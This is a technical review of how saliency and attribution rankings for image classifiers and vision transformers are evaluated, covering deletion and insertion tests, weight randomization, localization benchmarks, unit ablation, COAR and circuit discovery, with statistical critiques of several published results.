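Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. The sample covers a few open venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but without details of the adaptation a reader can't tell which of the many possible maps a paper shows. For gradient-times-activation rankings in general, the necessary settings are:

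- the model and its weights, the input size, and the patch size
- the output that the gradient starts from, such as the "dog" logit or "dog" minus "cat"
- the layer and the exact activation within it, including whether it comes before or after a normalization
- the formula, including any averaging of gradients and any change to the backward pass
- the baseline and, if it is an average or a matched image, the images behind it
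- the treatment of signs, and whether scores are added or averaged over channels, heads, positions and images
- the treatment of class and register tokens, with their share of the total score
- any enlargement or rescaling of the map, with the original range of scores

For example, a sufficient description might read: "We used ViT-B/16 with the named ImageNet weights on 224 by 224 pixel images, and attributed the logit of the predicted class. At the output of the first normalization in block 12 of 12, we subtracted a baseline from the activation and multiplied the difference by the unmodified gradient. The baseline was the average patch token at that point over 10,000 validation images. For each patch, we summed the signed products over all 768 dimensions. We left the class token out of the map and report its score separately. We did not enlarge or rescale the map."

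## Testing a ranking of patches

Two people who follow such a description will produce the same ranking, but the ranking can still be wrong. Nobody has a list of the patches that a classifier used, so a test has to compare the ranking with something measurable, such as the model's output on masked copies of the image or the position of the object in the photograph.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked patch with a reference value such as grey and records the model's probability for the class. It then replaces the second patch as well, and continues until nothing of the image remains. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the patches in the same order. Schinagl and colleagues write both scores as averages over all N steps:

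deletion = (1/N) Σₖ P(image without its top k patches)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ P(image with only its top k patches)

Each average is the area under a curve that plots probability against the share of the image removed or added. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table shows the results for one ranking and its reverse on a four-patch image with a "dog" probability of 0.9.

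| Test and ranking | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deletion, D C B A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, D C B A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Inserting patches in the order A, B, C, D produces the same images, apart from the endpoints, as deleting them in the order D, C, B, A. An insertion test with a grey reference is therefore much the same as a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked patches first.

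Both tests use only the order of the patches, so a top score that is a hundred times too large doesn't change the result. They also remove patches together, whereas activation times gradient estimates the effect of removing each patch alone. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the label, removing one ear changes little, so an accurate ranking of single effects puts both near the bottom. That ranking does poorly on the deletion test, because removing both ears early would lower the probability sooner. A poor deletion score can therefore mean that the effect of removing patches together differs from the sum of their single effects, even if every score is right.

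The tests also usually record a probability, although the scores are usually computed for a logit. With two classes, a logit difference of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. When a prediction is confident, removing the first patches can therefore halve the logit difference while barely changing the probability.

### The trouble with masked images

A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike the images the model saw in training, so the probability may fall because of the squares themselves rather than the missing evidence.

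*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) suggests that the way an image is damaged strongly affects the scores. The paper tested convolutional networks on 3,000 ImageNet images, removing pixels instead of patches. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. The likely explanation is that integrated gradients scatters its top pixels over the image. Removing them leaves holes that quickly disrupt a classifier, but inserting them on a blank background produces nothing recognizable. If so, both of its scores reflect the texture of the map more than which parts of the image the model used.

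Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR scores the pixels in every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring share in each with an average colour. It then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images altered in this way, a drop in accuracy more plausibly reflects lost information. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. The exceptions were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

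ROAR, though, measures how much information about the class the removed pixels held that the rest of the image doesn't, which depends on the dataset as much as on the original model. Suppose the original model recognizes dogs by their ears, and a ranking correctly puts the ears first. With the ears removed, the retrained model can learn to recognize dogs by their tails, and its accuracy barely drops. ROAR also requires training a model for every method and every share of pixels removed.

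The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained model can learn to recognize. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD to make the holes harder to detect. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and needs no retraining.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. The image then looks natural, but if the patch contained an ear, the model may use the rest of the head to generate another one. If it does, the classifier's output stays the same and the ear looks unimportant. The result depends on the inpainting model as well as the classifier.

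Fine-tuning the classifier on images with random patches missing also brings masked images into the training distribution. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse et al., 2024) does this, then deletes single patches and compares each drop in the output with the patch's score. Deleting one patch at a time is much closer than cumulative deletion to what activation times gradient estimates. However, fine-tuning changes the classifier, so the model being tested is not quite the one to be explained.

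I would trust a deletion result more if it held up under several of these replacements. Few studies try more than one kind. Schinagl and colleagues at least average their results over black, grey and blurred reference images, although averaging can hide differences between the results.

### Methods that win their own tests

A method usually scores best on the deletion test in the paper that introduces it. *What Helps—and What Hurts* is a typical case. It introduces BiCAM, which adds up signed maps from the later layers. Its deletion test sets the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 to zero one by one, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and takes the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. These are the results on ImageNet.

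| Method | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 |
| AGCAM (attention with gradients) | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |

BiCAM has the best difference between the two removal orders, but AGCAM does slightly better when the highest-ranked patches are removed first. BiCAM's lead comes from the bottom of the ranking, where it better identifies patches that can be removed with little effect on the model's output. That would be more useful to someone who wants to discard patches than to a clinician who looks at the top three.

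The deletion and overlap tests can also favor different settings. BiCAM uses a temperature to soften its attention weights. On a second dataset, VOC 2012, raising it from 2 to 3 improved the deletion difference from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap between the map and the object from 0.370 to 0.206. The paper uses a temperature of 2, which makes the maps somewhat less faithful but a better match to the object.

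Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, optimizes for the test itself by training a network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they replace the hard ranking with a smooth approximation during training. On 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. TIS, which removes subsets of patch tokens and needs no such training, scored 0.142 and 0.638. AHA beat TIS on both measures only after three further optimization steps on each test image, when it scored 0.1215 and 0.6485. With ViT-B/32, TIS still had a slightly better insertion score after those steps.

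Another measure multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and records how much the model's confidence drops. On ViT-B/16, the average drop was 11.2% for TIS and 12.5% for AHA with the additional steps, so AHA's lead disappeared on a measure it had not optimized. (Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.)

Search methods take the same approach without training a network. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for a fixed number of regions that keep the model's output high when everything else is masked. That output is one point on the insertion curve, so a good insertion score is close to guaranteed. None of these comparisons includes plain input times gradient, so they don't show how far behind it would be.

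### High scores through the wrong channels

A map can also earn a high insertion score while misleading readers about the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan deliberately built such maps with an optimizer called EQO. It chooses which pixels to keep at five levels, from 10% to 90% of the image, to maximize the class logit. The average of the five masks gives the ranking.

They then checked whether the masked images reach their high probability through the same channels as the intact image. For each photograph, they set channels in the last convolutional block to zero one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability the most, until the probability had fallen to half or less. They kept those channels at zero and repeated the insertion test. The ablation ratio is

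ρ = (insertion score with those channels at zero) / (ordinary insertion score).

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | ρ, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.347 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

Grad-CAM's insertion score fell by about 61% (a ratio of 0.388) when the network lost those channels. By design, losing them cut the intact image's probability by at least half, so a ratio below 0.5 is roughly what we would expect if the masked images depend on the same channels. EQO kept about 80% of its score. The network classifies EQO's masked images correctly mostly through channels that the intact image doesn't rely on, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

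As a control, they removed the same number of channels at random from VGG-16. The ratio was then about 0.995 for every method, so the drop for Grad-CAM comes from which channels they removed, not how many.

A second check ran EQO on an entirely black image, with each of the other classes as the target in turn. EQO could only blend black with a uniform reference colour, yet ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of the trials. The masks themselves can evidently form patterns that the model classifies as an object.

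Rerouting is a proven fault of this one optimizer, and Grad-CAM, with its low ratio, shows no sign of it. The finding matters more for methods that optimize the insertion score directly. Schinagl and colleagues take precautions, such as masking whole regions and varying the grid during training, and an ablation ratio for AHA would show whether these are enough. Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any optimization step that would push an activation further from its value on the intact image. On VGG-16, this lowered the ratio to 0.360 and the insertion score from 0.729 to 0.512.

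The ratio is less informative for transformers. On DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, masking patch tokens instead of channels gave EQO a ratio of 0.453, slightly below AttnLRP's 0.467, although the black-image test still exposed EQO in 99.5% of trials. Setting channels to zero can also put a network into a state it never reaches on real images, so the ratio has some of the same weakness as the masking tests it is meant to check.

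### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no masking. The test computes a map, replaces the weights of the model's last layer with random values, and computes the map again. It then randomizes the layer below as well, and continues down to the first layer. At each stage, it compares the new map with the original by rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the model learned.

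"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that randomizing a model's upper layers had very little effect on the maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed much more. The paper also tests whether a model trained on random labels produces different maps from a normally trained model.

Input times gradient is hard to judge by randomizing the weights, because that changes the gradient but not the input. Suppose half the patches have pixel values ten times as large as the other half, and the size of the gradient varies only between 1 and 2. The bright patches score between 10 and 20 in absolute value, and the dim ones between 1 and 2. Randomization replaces every gradient, but every bright patch still outranks every dim one. Ranked by absolute value, the patches' scores before and after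 randomization correlate at about 0.75, even though the gradients are unrelated. If the signs of the gradients are also random, the signed scores correlate at about zero. Sundararajan and Taly made this objection soon after the test appeared. It means that whether a method passes can depend on whether someone took absolute values.

Later critics questioned the comparison between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so the activations in those layers still preserve the outlines of the image. Maps from a method that uses those activations should therefore keep some of the image's structure. They also show that noisy maps have an advantage, since noise never resembles the original map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contains one prominent object, even an untrained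 network may respond most strongly to it, so a map that stays on the object after randomization needn't be faulty.

Hedström and colleagues (2023) propose two revisions in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The first averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomizes the whole model and checks whether the map becomes more disordered, rather than measuring how much it changes.

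No version of the test can show that a ranking is right. A method that assigned new random scores each time would pass the original test perfectly. The test is useful for rejecting methods that ignore the model, but much less useful for choosing among those that pass.

### Does the map find the object?

Localization tests compare the map with a person's annotation of where the object is. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its single highest pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. The energy measure takes the whole map and computes the share of the total score that falls on the object's exact outline:

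energy = (sum of scores on the object) / (sum of all scores).

The hit rate and the energy both depend on how much of the image the object fills. In the ImageNet images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points hit 61% of the time. The exact outlines cover only 18%, so a uniform map has an energy of 0.18.

Objects in these photographs are also usually near the centre. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed map that peaks in the middle of the frame and ignores the image. It scored close to the maximum in the pointing game and beat every real method on two other measures of overlap with the object.

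Even a demanding localization test checks whether the map highlights the object a person identified, rather than the patches the model relied on. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a map that correctly highlights the water fails the test, while one that always outlines the boat passes and hides the classifier's reliance on water, a fault someone might have computed the map to find.

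### Thirteen methods on eight models

Nishankar and colleagues published their benchmark in August 2026. It applies 13 methods to eight models: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, and five newer designs that change or restrict attention. The methods explain each model's predicted class on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with object outlines. The table gives the results for four models. GradientSHAP resembles integrated gradients with random baselines, and the last three methods measure the output on masked images.

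| Method | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, Swin-B | Pointing, EfficientViT-B2 | Energy, ResNet-50 | Energy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
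| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | – | – |
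| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – | – |

Input times gradient scores 0.86 on ResNet-50 but only 0.64 on ViT-B/16, where a random point scores about 0.61. Across all eight models, only input times gradient and the plain gradient do significantly worse than SmoothGrad, the leading method, in the benchmark's statistical test. The two have nearly the same scores on most models, so multiplying by the input hardly helps.

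The energy scores are less discouraging. When the object covers 18% of the image, an energy of 0.31 means that a pixel on the object scores, on average, about twice as much as a pixel elsewhere. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the ratio is nearly six. None of the methods measured puts more than 60% of its energy on the object for any model, and Grad-CAM on Swin-B has a perfect pointing score but an energy of only 0.51. Nishankar and colleagues computed energy for just six of the 13 methods, so the 60% limit does not cover the masking methods, integrated gradients or AttnLRP.

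A method's rank on one model poorly predicts its rank on another. Pointing-game rankings correlate at 0.35 on average between pairs of models, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation is 0.17. A few unstable methods account for much of the disagreement. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.48 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and leaving out Grad-CAM++ alone raises it to about 0.73. The models also range from 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences that seem to come from design may come from size.

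The benchmark also measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Lower scores mean steadier maps. Input times gradient scores 0.91 on ResNet-50 and 3.29 on ViT-B/16, while SmoothGrad scores 0.24 and 0.70. A few images can dominate these averages. Grad-CAM++ averages 17.18 on ViT-B/16, but in a rerun on 100 images its median score was 2.03 and its worst was 523.

Two choices limit how far these results apply to patch rankings. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before testing it, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class can be the top pixel in the pointing game. They also test individual pixels rather than patches. Summing signed products within each patch cancels some of the noise, so the highest patch may well be on the object even when the highest pixel isn't. The poor result for input times gradient on ViT-B/16 is therefore a reason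 for caution about pixel maps, but only indirect evidence about patch sums or scores from deeper layers.

All the results come from a single random seed, and the sample may be smaller than it seems. *HiLRP*, which shares a lead author with the benchmark, reports nearly all the same pointing scores but gives the sample as 100 images. For three of the models (PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1), all 33 pointing scores are multiples of 0.02. With 50 images every score would be a multiple of 0.02, but with 1,000 images only about half would be. A score of 0.64 has a standard error of 0.015 with 1,000 images, so it is probably a little better than chance. With 100 images the standard error is 0.048, which is too large to distinguish the score from chance.

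### When a faithfulness score is only noise

The benchmark's faithfulness correlation, which masks random sets of pixels, whereas Šula's version masked patches, didn't distinguish between the methods. Every average fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test for any difference between the methods gave p = 0.57.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of modern vision transformers. Masking an important region barely changes the prediction, so there is nothing for the scores to correlate with. That is plausible, but the values for ResNet-50 are equally uninformative, and the settings alone could produce them. Each set contains only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels (0.4%), scattered at random, and masking them would have little effect on most models' predictions.

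The benchmark also uses only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread between images in the benchmark's results. Šula masked 20 whole patches at a time, at least a tenth of the image, and got correlations between 0.25 and 0.53 on vision transformers, so the measure can work on these models if the masked area is large enough.

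*HiLRP* proposes two replacements. One is completeness, which it calls conservation. The paper extends AttnLRP to five models that its rules don't fully cover, and the scores add up to zero on four of them and to three times the logit on the fifth. The same maps score between 0.80 and 0.98 in the pointing game, so a localization test alone would not reveal the problem. *HiLRP*'s own maps add up to between 13% and 77% of the logit, which is better but far from complete. A correct total also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, as the earlier examples showed.

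The other replacement compares the map with Shapley values. To estimate them, one cuts the image into segments, reveals the segments in a random order, records how much each changes the output, and averages over many orders. A redundant ear gets credit because it appears before the other ear in some orders. *HiLRP* reports these rank correlations for 50 images with 64 orders per image.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
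|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The new method again does best, but it clearly beats Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2. The low values for the plain gradient and integrated gradients are consistent with their weak results in the pointing game. However, Shapley values are computed from partly masked images, so the objection to deletion tests also applies to them.

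### Images with known evidence

Synthetic images avoid much of the masking problem, because a computer can draw the same scene with one part missing. Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds (2023) for this purpose, using computer-generated birds whose species differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. To measure how much the beak matters to a classifier, one renders the same bird without a beak and records the drop in the output. The test then adds up the map's scores on each part and compares the totals with the measured drops. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is similar to images the classifier was trained on.

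This test comes closer than any other here to comparing a patch score with the effect of the intervention it estimates. That effect is measured on the model being tested, so the beak has zero importance for a classifier that ignores beaks, whatever the designers of the birds intended. Hesse and colleagues used the test on 24 combinations of models and explanation methods.

Other benchmarks control which parts of an image the model can use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange several images in a grid and connect each output to only one of them, so any nonzero score on the other images is wrong. Input times gradient always passes this test because the gradient is zero wherever a pixel can't affect the output. Grad-CAM can fail because it averages gradients over positions. The test detects these errors, but it can't show whether a method ranks patches correctly within the connected image.

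FunnyBirds can test that order, but only for a few large parts on simple drawings. A beak may cover several patches, and the test doesn't check how the map ranks those patches against each other. The classifiers are also trained on the synthetic birds, so their features may differ from those of a model trained on photographs. Rankings of methods agree only weakly between models tested on the same photographs, so a method that does best on drawn birds may not do best on a pathology image.

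## Testing a ranking of units

To test a ranking of units, the tester ablates or patches a unit and compares the change in the output with the change its score predicted. Ablating a unit leaves the photograph intact, which avoids one problem of deletion tests.

### Sampling the whole ranking

The tester scores every unit, then picks units from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and ablates or patches each one separately. The replacement value has to match the baseline assumed in computing the scores, and the measured output has to be the one the scores were computed for. Otherwise, a low correlation between the scores and the measured effects may come from the mismatch rather than from errors in the estimate.

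The table gives made-up results for six units in one layer.

| Unit | Score | Measured drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F | 0 | 4.5 |

If the tester ablates only the top three units, the rank correlation between scores and effects is 1. With all six units, it falls to 0.43, because F has the second-largest effect but, like a saturated unit, a score of zero. The correlation of 0.92 that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for activation times gradient came from filters at the top of a ranking, so it doesn't rule out units like F that have large effects but low scores.

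Ruling out large effects among low-ranked units takes a large sample. Suppose someone ranks ViT-Base's 36,864 MLP neurons, ablates 200 drawn at random from below the top 1,000, and finds no large effect. With 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of these lower-ranked neurons, or more than 500, could still have a large effect. Lowering that limit to 50 neurons takes about 2,150 ablations, still far fewer than ablating every neuron would take.

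Most testers will want to sample the top of the ranking more densely, since that is the part people look at. The overall correlation then no longer describes the whole layer, so it is better to report a separate correlation for each part of the ranking.

Single ablations also miss redundancy. If removing D and E together lowered the logit by 3, their single effects of 0.4 and 0.2 would badly understate what they do together. Ye's sorting models showed losses of this kind. Testers also need single ablations, because removing A and C together would not show that most of the effect comes from A. With both measurements, the tester can subtract the sum of the single effects from the joint effect to find the part that single scores can't predict.

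The last step is to compare removing the top units with removing random ones. Removing any 20 channels may lower the logit, and the effect may be larger in a late layer than in an early one. Each random set should therefore have the same number of units from each layer as the top set. The tester should draw many random sets to see how much their effects vary.

For sparse autoencoder latents, a random control is too easy to beat. Only a small share of 49,152 latents is active on a given photograph, so a random set of 20 may contain none that could have an effect. Drawing the random latents from those active on the same image makes the comparison fairer.

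### Random subsets and a linear fit

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested unit scores against joint ablations in three image classifiers. Their own method, COAR (component attribution via regression), learns the scores from such ablations. It picks a random subset of the model's components, sets their weights to zero, and records the output on an image. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of components left intact:

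output ≈ b + Σ wⱼ, summed over the components j that were not ablated.

The coefficient wⱼ is component j's score. The output is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 2,306 filters | 22,720 filters | 82,944 rows of weight matrices |
| Share ablated each time | 10% | 5% | 5% |
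| Random subsets for the fit | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

(CIFAR-10 is a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes.)

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets, predicted each output by adding up the scores of the remaining components, and correlated the predictions with the measured outputs. They did this separately for each image and averaged the correlations. They compared COAR with four other scores:

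- leave-one-out, the exact effect of ablating one component
- gradient times parameters, the linear estimate of that effect
- conductance
- internal influence

Gradient times parameters sounds like a different method from gradient times activation, but for a convolutional filter without a bias the two are identical. The filter's output at position p is z(p) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ(p), where the xᵢ(p) are its inputs there. By the chain rule, the gradient for weight wᵢ is Σ g(p) · xᵢ(p) over all positions, where g(p) is the gradient at the filter's output. Multiplying by wᵢ and adding over the weights gives

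Σᵢ wᵢ · ∂F/∂wᵢ = Σₚ g(p) · z(p),

which is the filter's activation times its gradient, summed over positions. For the two ResNets, this baseline therefore amounts to the simple score, taken at the filter's direct output.

On ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the four baselines. On the small ResNet-18, COAR reached 0.74. COAR beat all four baselines on all three models, and conductance and internal influence did poorly on each.

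Leave-one-out is exact for single ablations, yet the sum of its scores explains only about 12% of the variation in the output when 1,136 filters are removed at once (0.34 squared). A gradient score that perfectly matched the effect of removing each filter alone would also get 0.34. Even correct single-filter effects therefore predict little about the output when a twentieth of the network is removed, so the low results for gradient scores in this test are not evidence that they estimate those effects badly.

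COAR also has an advantage because it fits its scores on the same kind of subset that the test uses. On ResNet-18, its correlation fell mildly, from 0.74 to 0.70 and then 0.68, as the ablated share rose from the 10% used for the fit to 12.5% and 15%. However, the scores do depend on the chosen share. In the earlier example of the dog's two ears, the output drops from 1 to 0 only when both are lost, so ablating one ear's unit matters only if the other unit is also in the random subset. With subsets of 5% of the units, that happens about one time in twenty, so each unit gets a coefficient of about 0.05. Leave-one-out gives 0, and subsets of half the units would give 0.5.

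COAR takes 100,000 forward passes per image on ResNet-50, compared with 22,720 for leave-one-out. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still did better with a fifth of its samples, which would require about as many passes as leave-one-out.

They also used the scores to choose which filters to ablate together to change a specific behavior. Removing the highest-scoring filters for a class could damage many other classes too, so they ranked filters by the difference between their average score on images of the class and their average on other images, relative to the uncertainty in that difference. Ablating the top eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on images where a small blue square often accompanied the label "airplane". Adding the square to test images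 then cut accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 filters restored it to 84%. A ranking can evidently be good enough for such edits even when its scores predict the effects of random joint ablations only moderately well.

### Scoring the connections

A unit's score combines all its downstream effects. If an attention head raises the "dog" logit by 5 through one MLP and lowers it by 5 through another, its score is zero. *Edge attribution patching* (Syed and colleagues) scores each connection, or edge, between two components separately.

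Because of the residual stream, the input of a later component v is a sum with one term for each earlier component u. The edge's score is the change in that term between the two matched inputs, multiplied by the gradient at v's input:

score(u → v) = (output of u on the corrupted input − output of u on the clean input) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where L is the chosen measure of the model's output. As with units, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all the scores. For a given u, the signed scores of its edges add up to the score of u as a whole. The method averages the scores over many input pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value, and keeps the top ones as a *circuit*, a small part of the model that is supposed to be enough for one task.

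The method fails completely for some choices of L. Some circuit studies measure how far the altered model's output distribution is from the original using a divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The unaltered model is at the minimum of this function, where every gradient is zero, so every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as a difference between logits.

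They also compared the estimates with activation patching, edge by edge, in a small language model that completes Python docstrings. Agreement was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to suggest that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

That reading doesn't follow from the two numbers. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02. The estimates and measurements therefore vary by almost the same amount, and the slope is low mainly because they agree poorly. But some edges with very large estimates were overestimated. When the researchers gradually moved the activation on such an edge towards its corrupted value, the output changed quickly, then flattened out.

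Even so, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges directly, on two of three language tasks. Finding a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others, which can work even when the individual estimates are poor. People had worked out the known circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues call them imperfect. They recommend using the estimates to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

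### Circuits in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient scores with direct patching on two vision models, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. It used a dataset that pairs each photograph with a copy in which a segmentation model has cut out the object and an inpainting model has filled the hole. For example, a photograph of a zebra on a savannah is paired with an image of the same savannah without the zebra.

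Their method, Vi-CD, starts with all the edges and, one edge at a time, replaces the edge's value with its value from the inpainted image. If the class logit changes by less than a set threshold, the edge keeps the replacement value for the rest of the search. Otherwise the edge stays in the circuit. To reduce the number of edges, they treat all the heads in a layer as one receiver, although each head still sends separately. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves roughly 2,000 edges instead of more than 11,000.

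They searched with 128 correctly classified images per class and judged a circuit by its accuracy on the class when all edges outside it carried values from the inpainted images. On ViT-B, Vi-CD kept almost all the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. Plain edge attribution patching did little better than removing edges at random. A version with integrated gradients did clearly better, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference, but it still needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for the same accuracy. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

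This result counts against plain gradient scores on vision transformers, but errors in the linear estimate may not explain the whole gap. Vi-CD tests each edge after removing many others, so when two edges are redundant, it can remove the first and then keep the second because removing both would change the output. Ranking edges once by their individual effects would put both near the bottom and lose both, even if every effect were exact. Ranking edges by the measured effect of patching each one alone in the intact model would separate the two explanations. The gain from integrated gradients suggests that errors in the linear estimate cause at least part of the gap.

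The accuracy measure also has a weakness, because all the test images for a circuit show the same class. A set of edges that raised the "zebra" logit on any image would score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes, and report that the merged circuits can tell the classes apart without further training.

To test how stable the circuits are, the researchers repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of 128 images. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, which for two circuits of 200 edges each means 150 to 178 shared edges. Two random sets of that size would share about 20, for a similarity of 0.05. Samples of 8 images gave less stable circuits than samples of 128, and edges that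 start at attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, since several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Part of the variation may also be chance, because a search with a fixed threshold can keep or drop a borderline edge depending on the sample, and each decision affects later ones. Either way, a single search is a poor guide to which borderline edges matter, so reporting how often each edge appears over repeated searches would be safer.

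Their experiments on changing the model's behaviour show why random controls are necessary. One benchmark inserts words such as weapon names into captions and counts how often the model picks a manipulated caption for a harmless image. The researchers suppressed the weapon-related direction in the activations along the edges of the circuits for three weapon classes.

| Edges used | Manipulated captions picked, circuit | Manipulated captions picked, random edges |
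|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.68% | 11.68% |
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

The random sets, which had as many edges as the circuits, achieved about 40% of the reduction. Part of the improvement therefore comes from disturbing the model at all, and someone who tested only the circuits would have attributed all of it to them. The remaining 60% is good evidence that the circuits matter.

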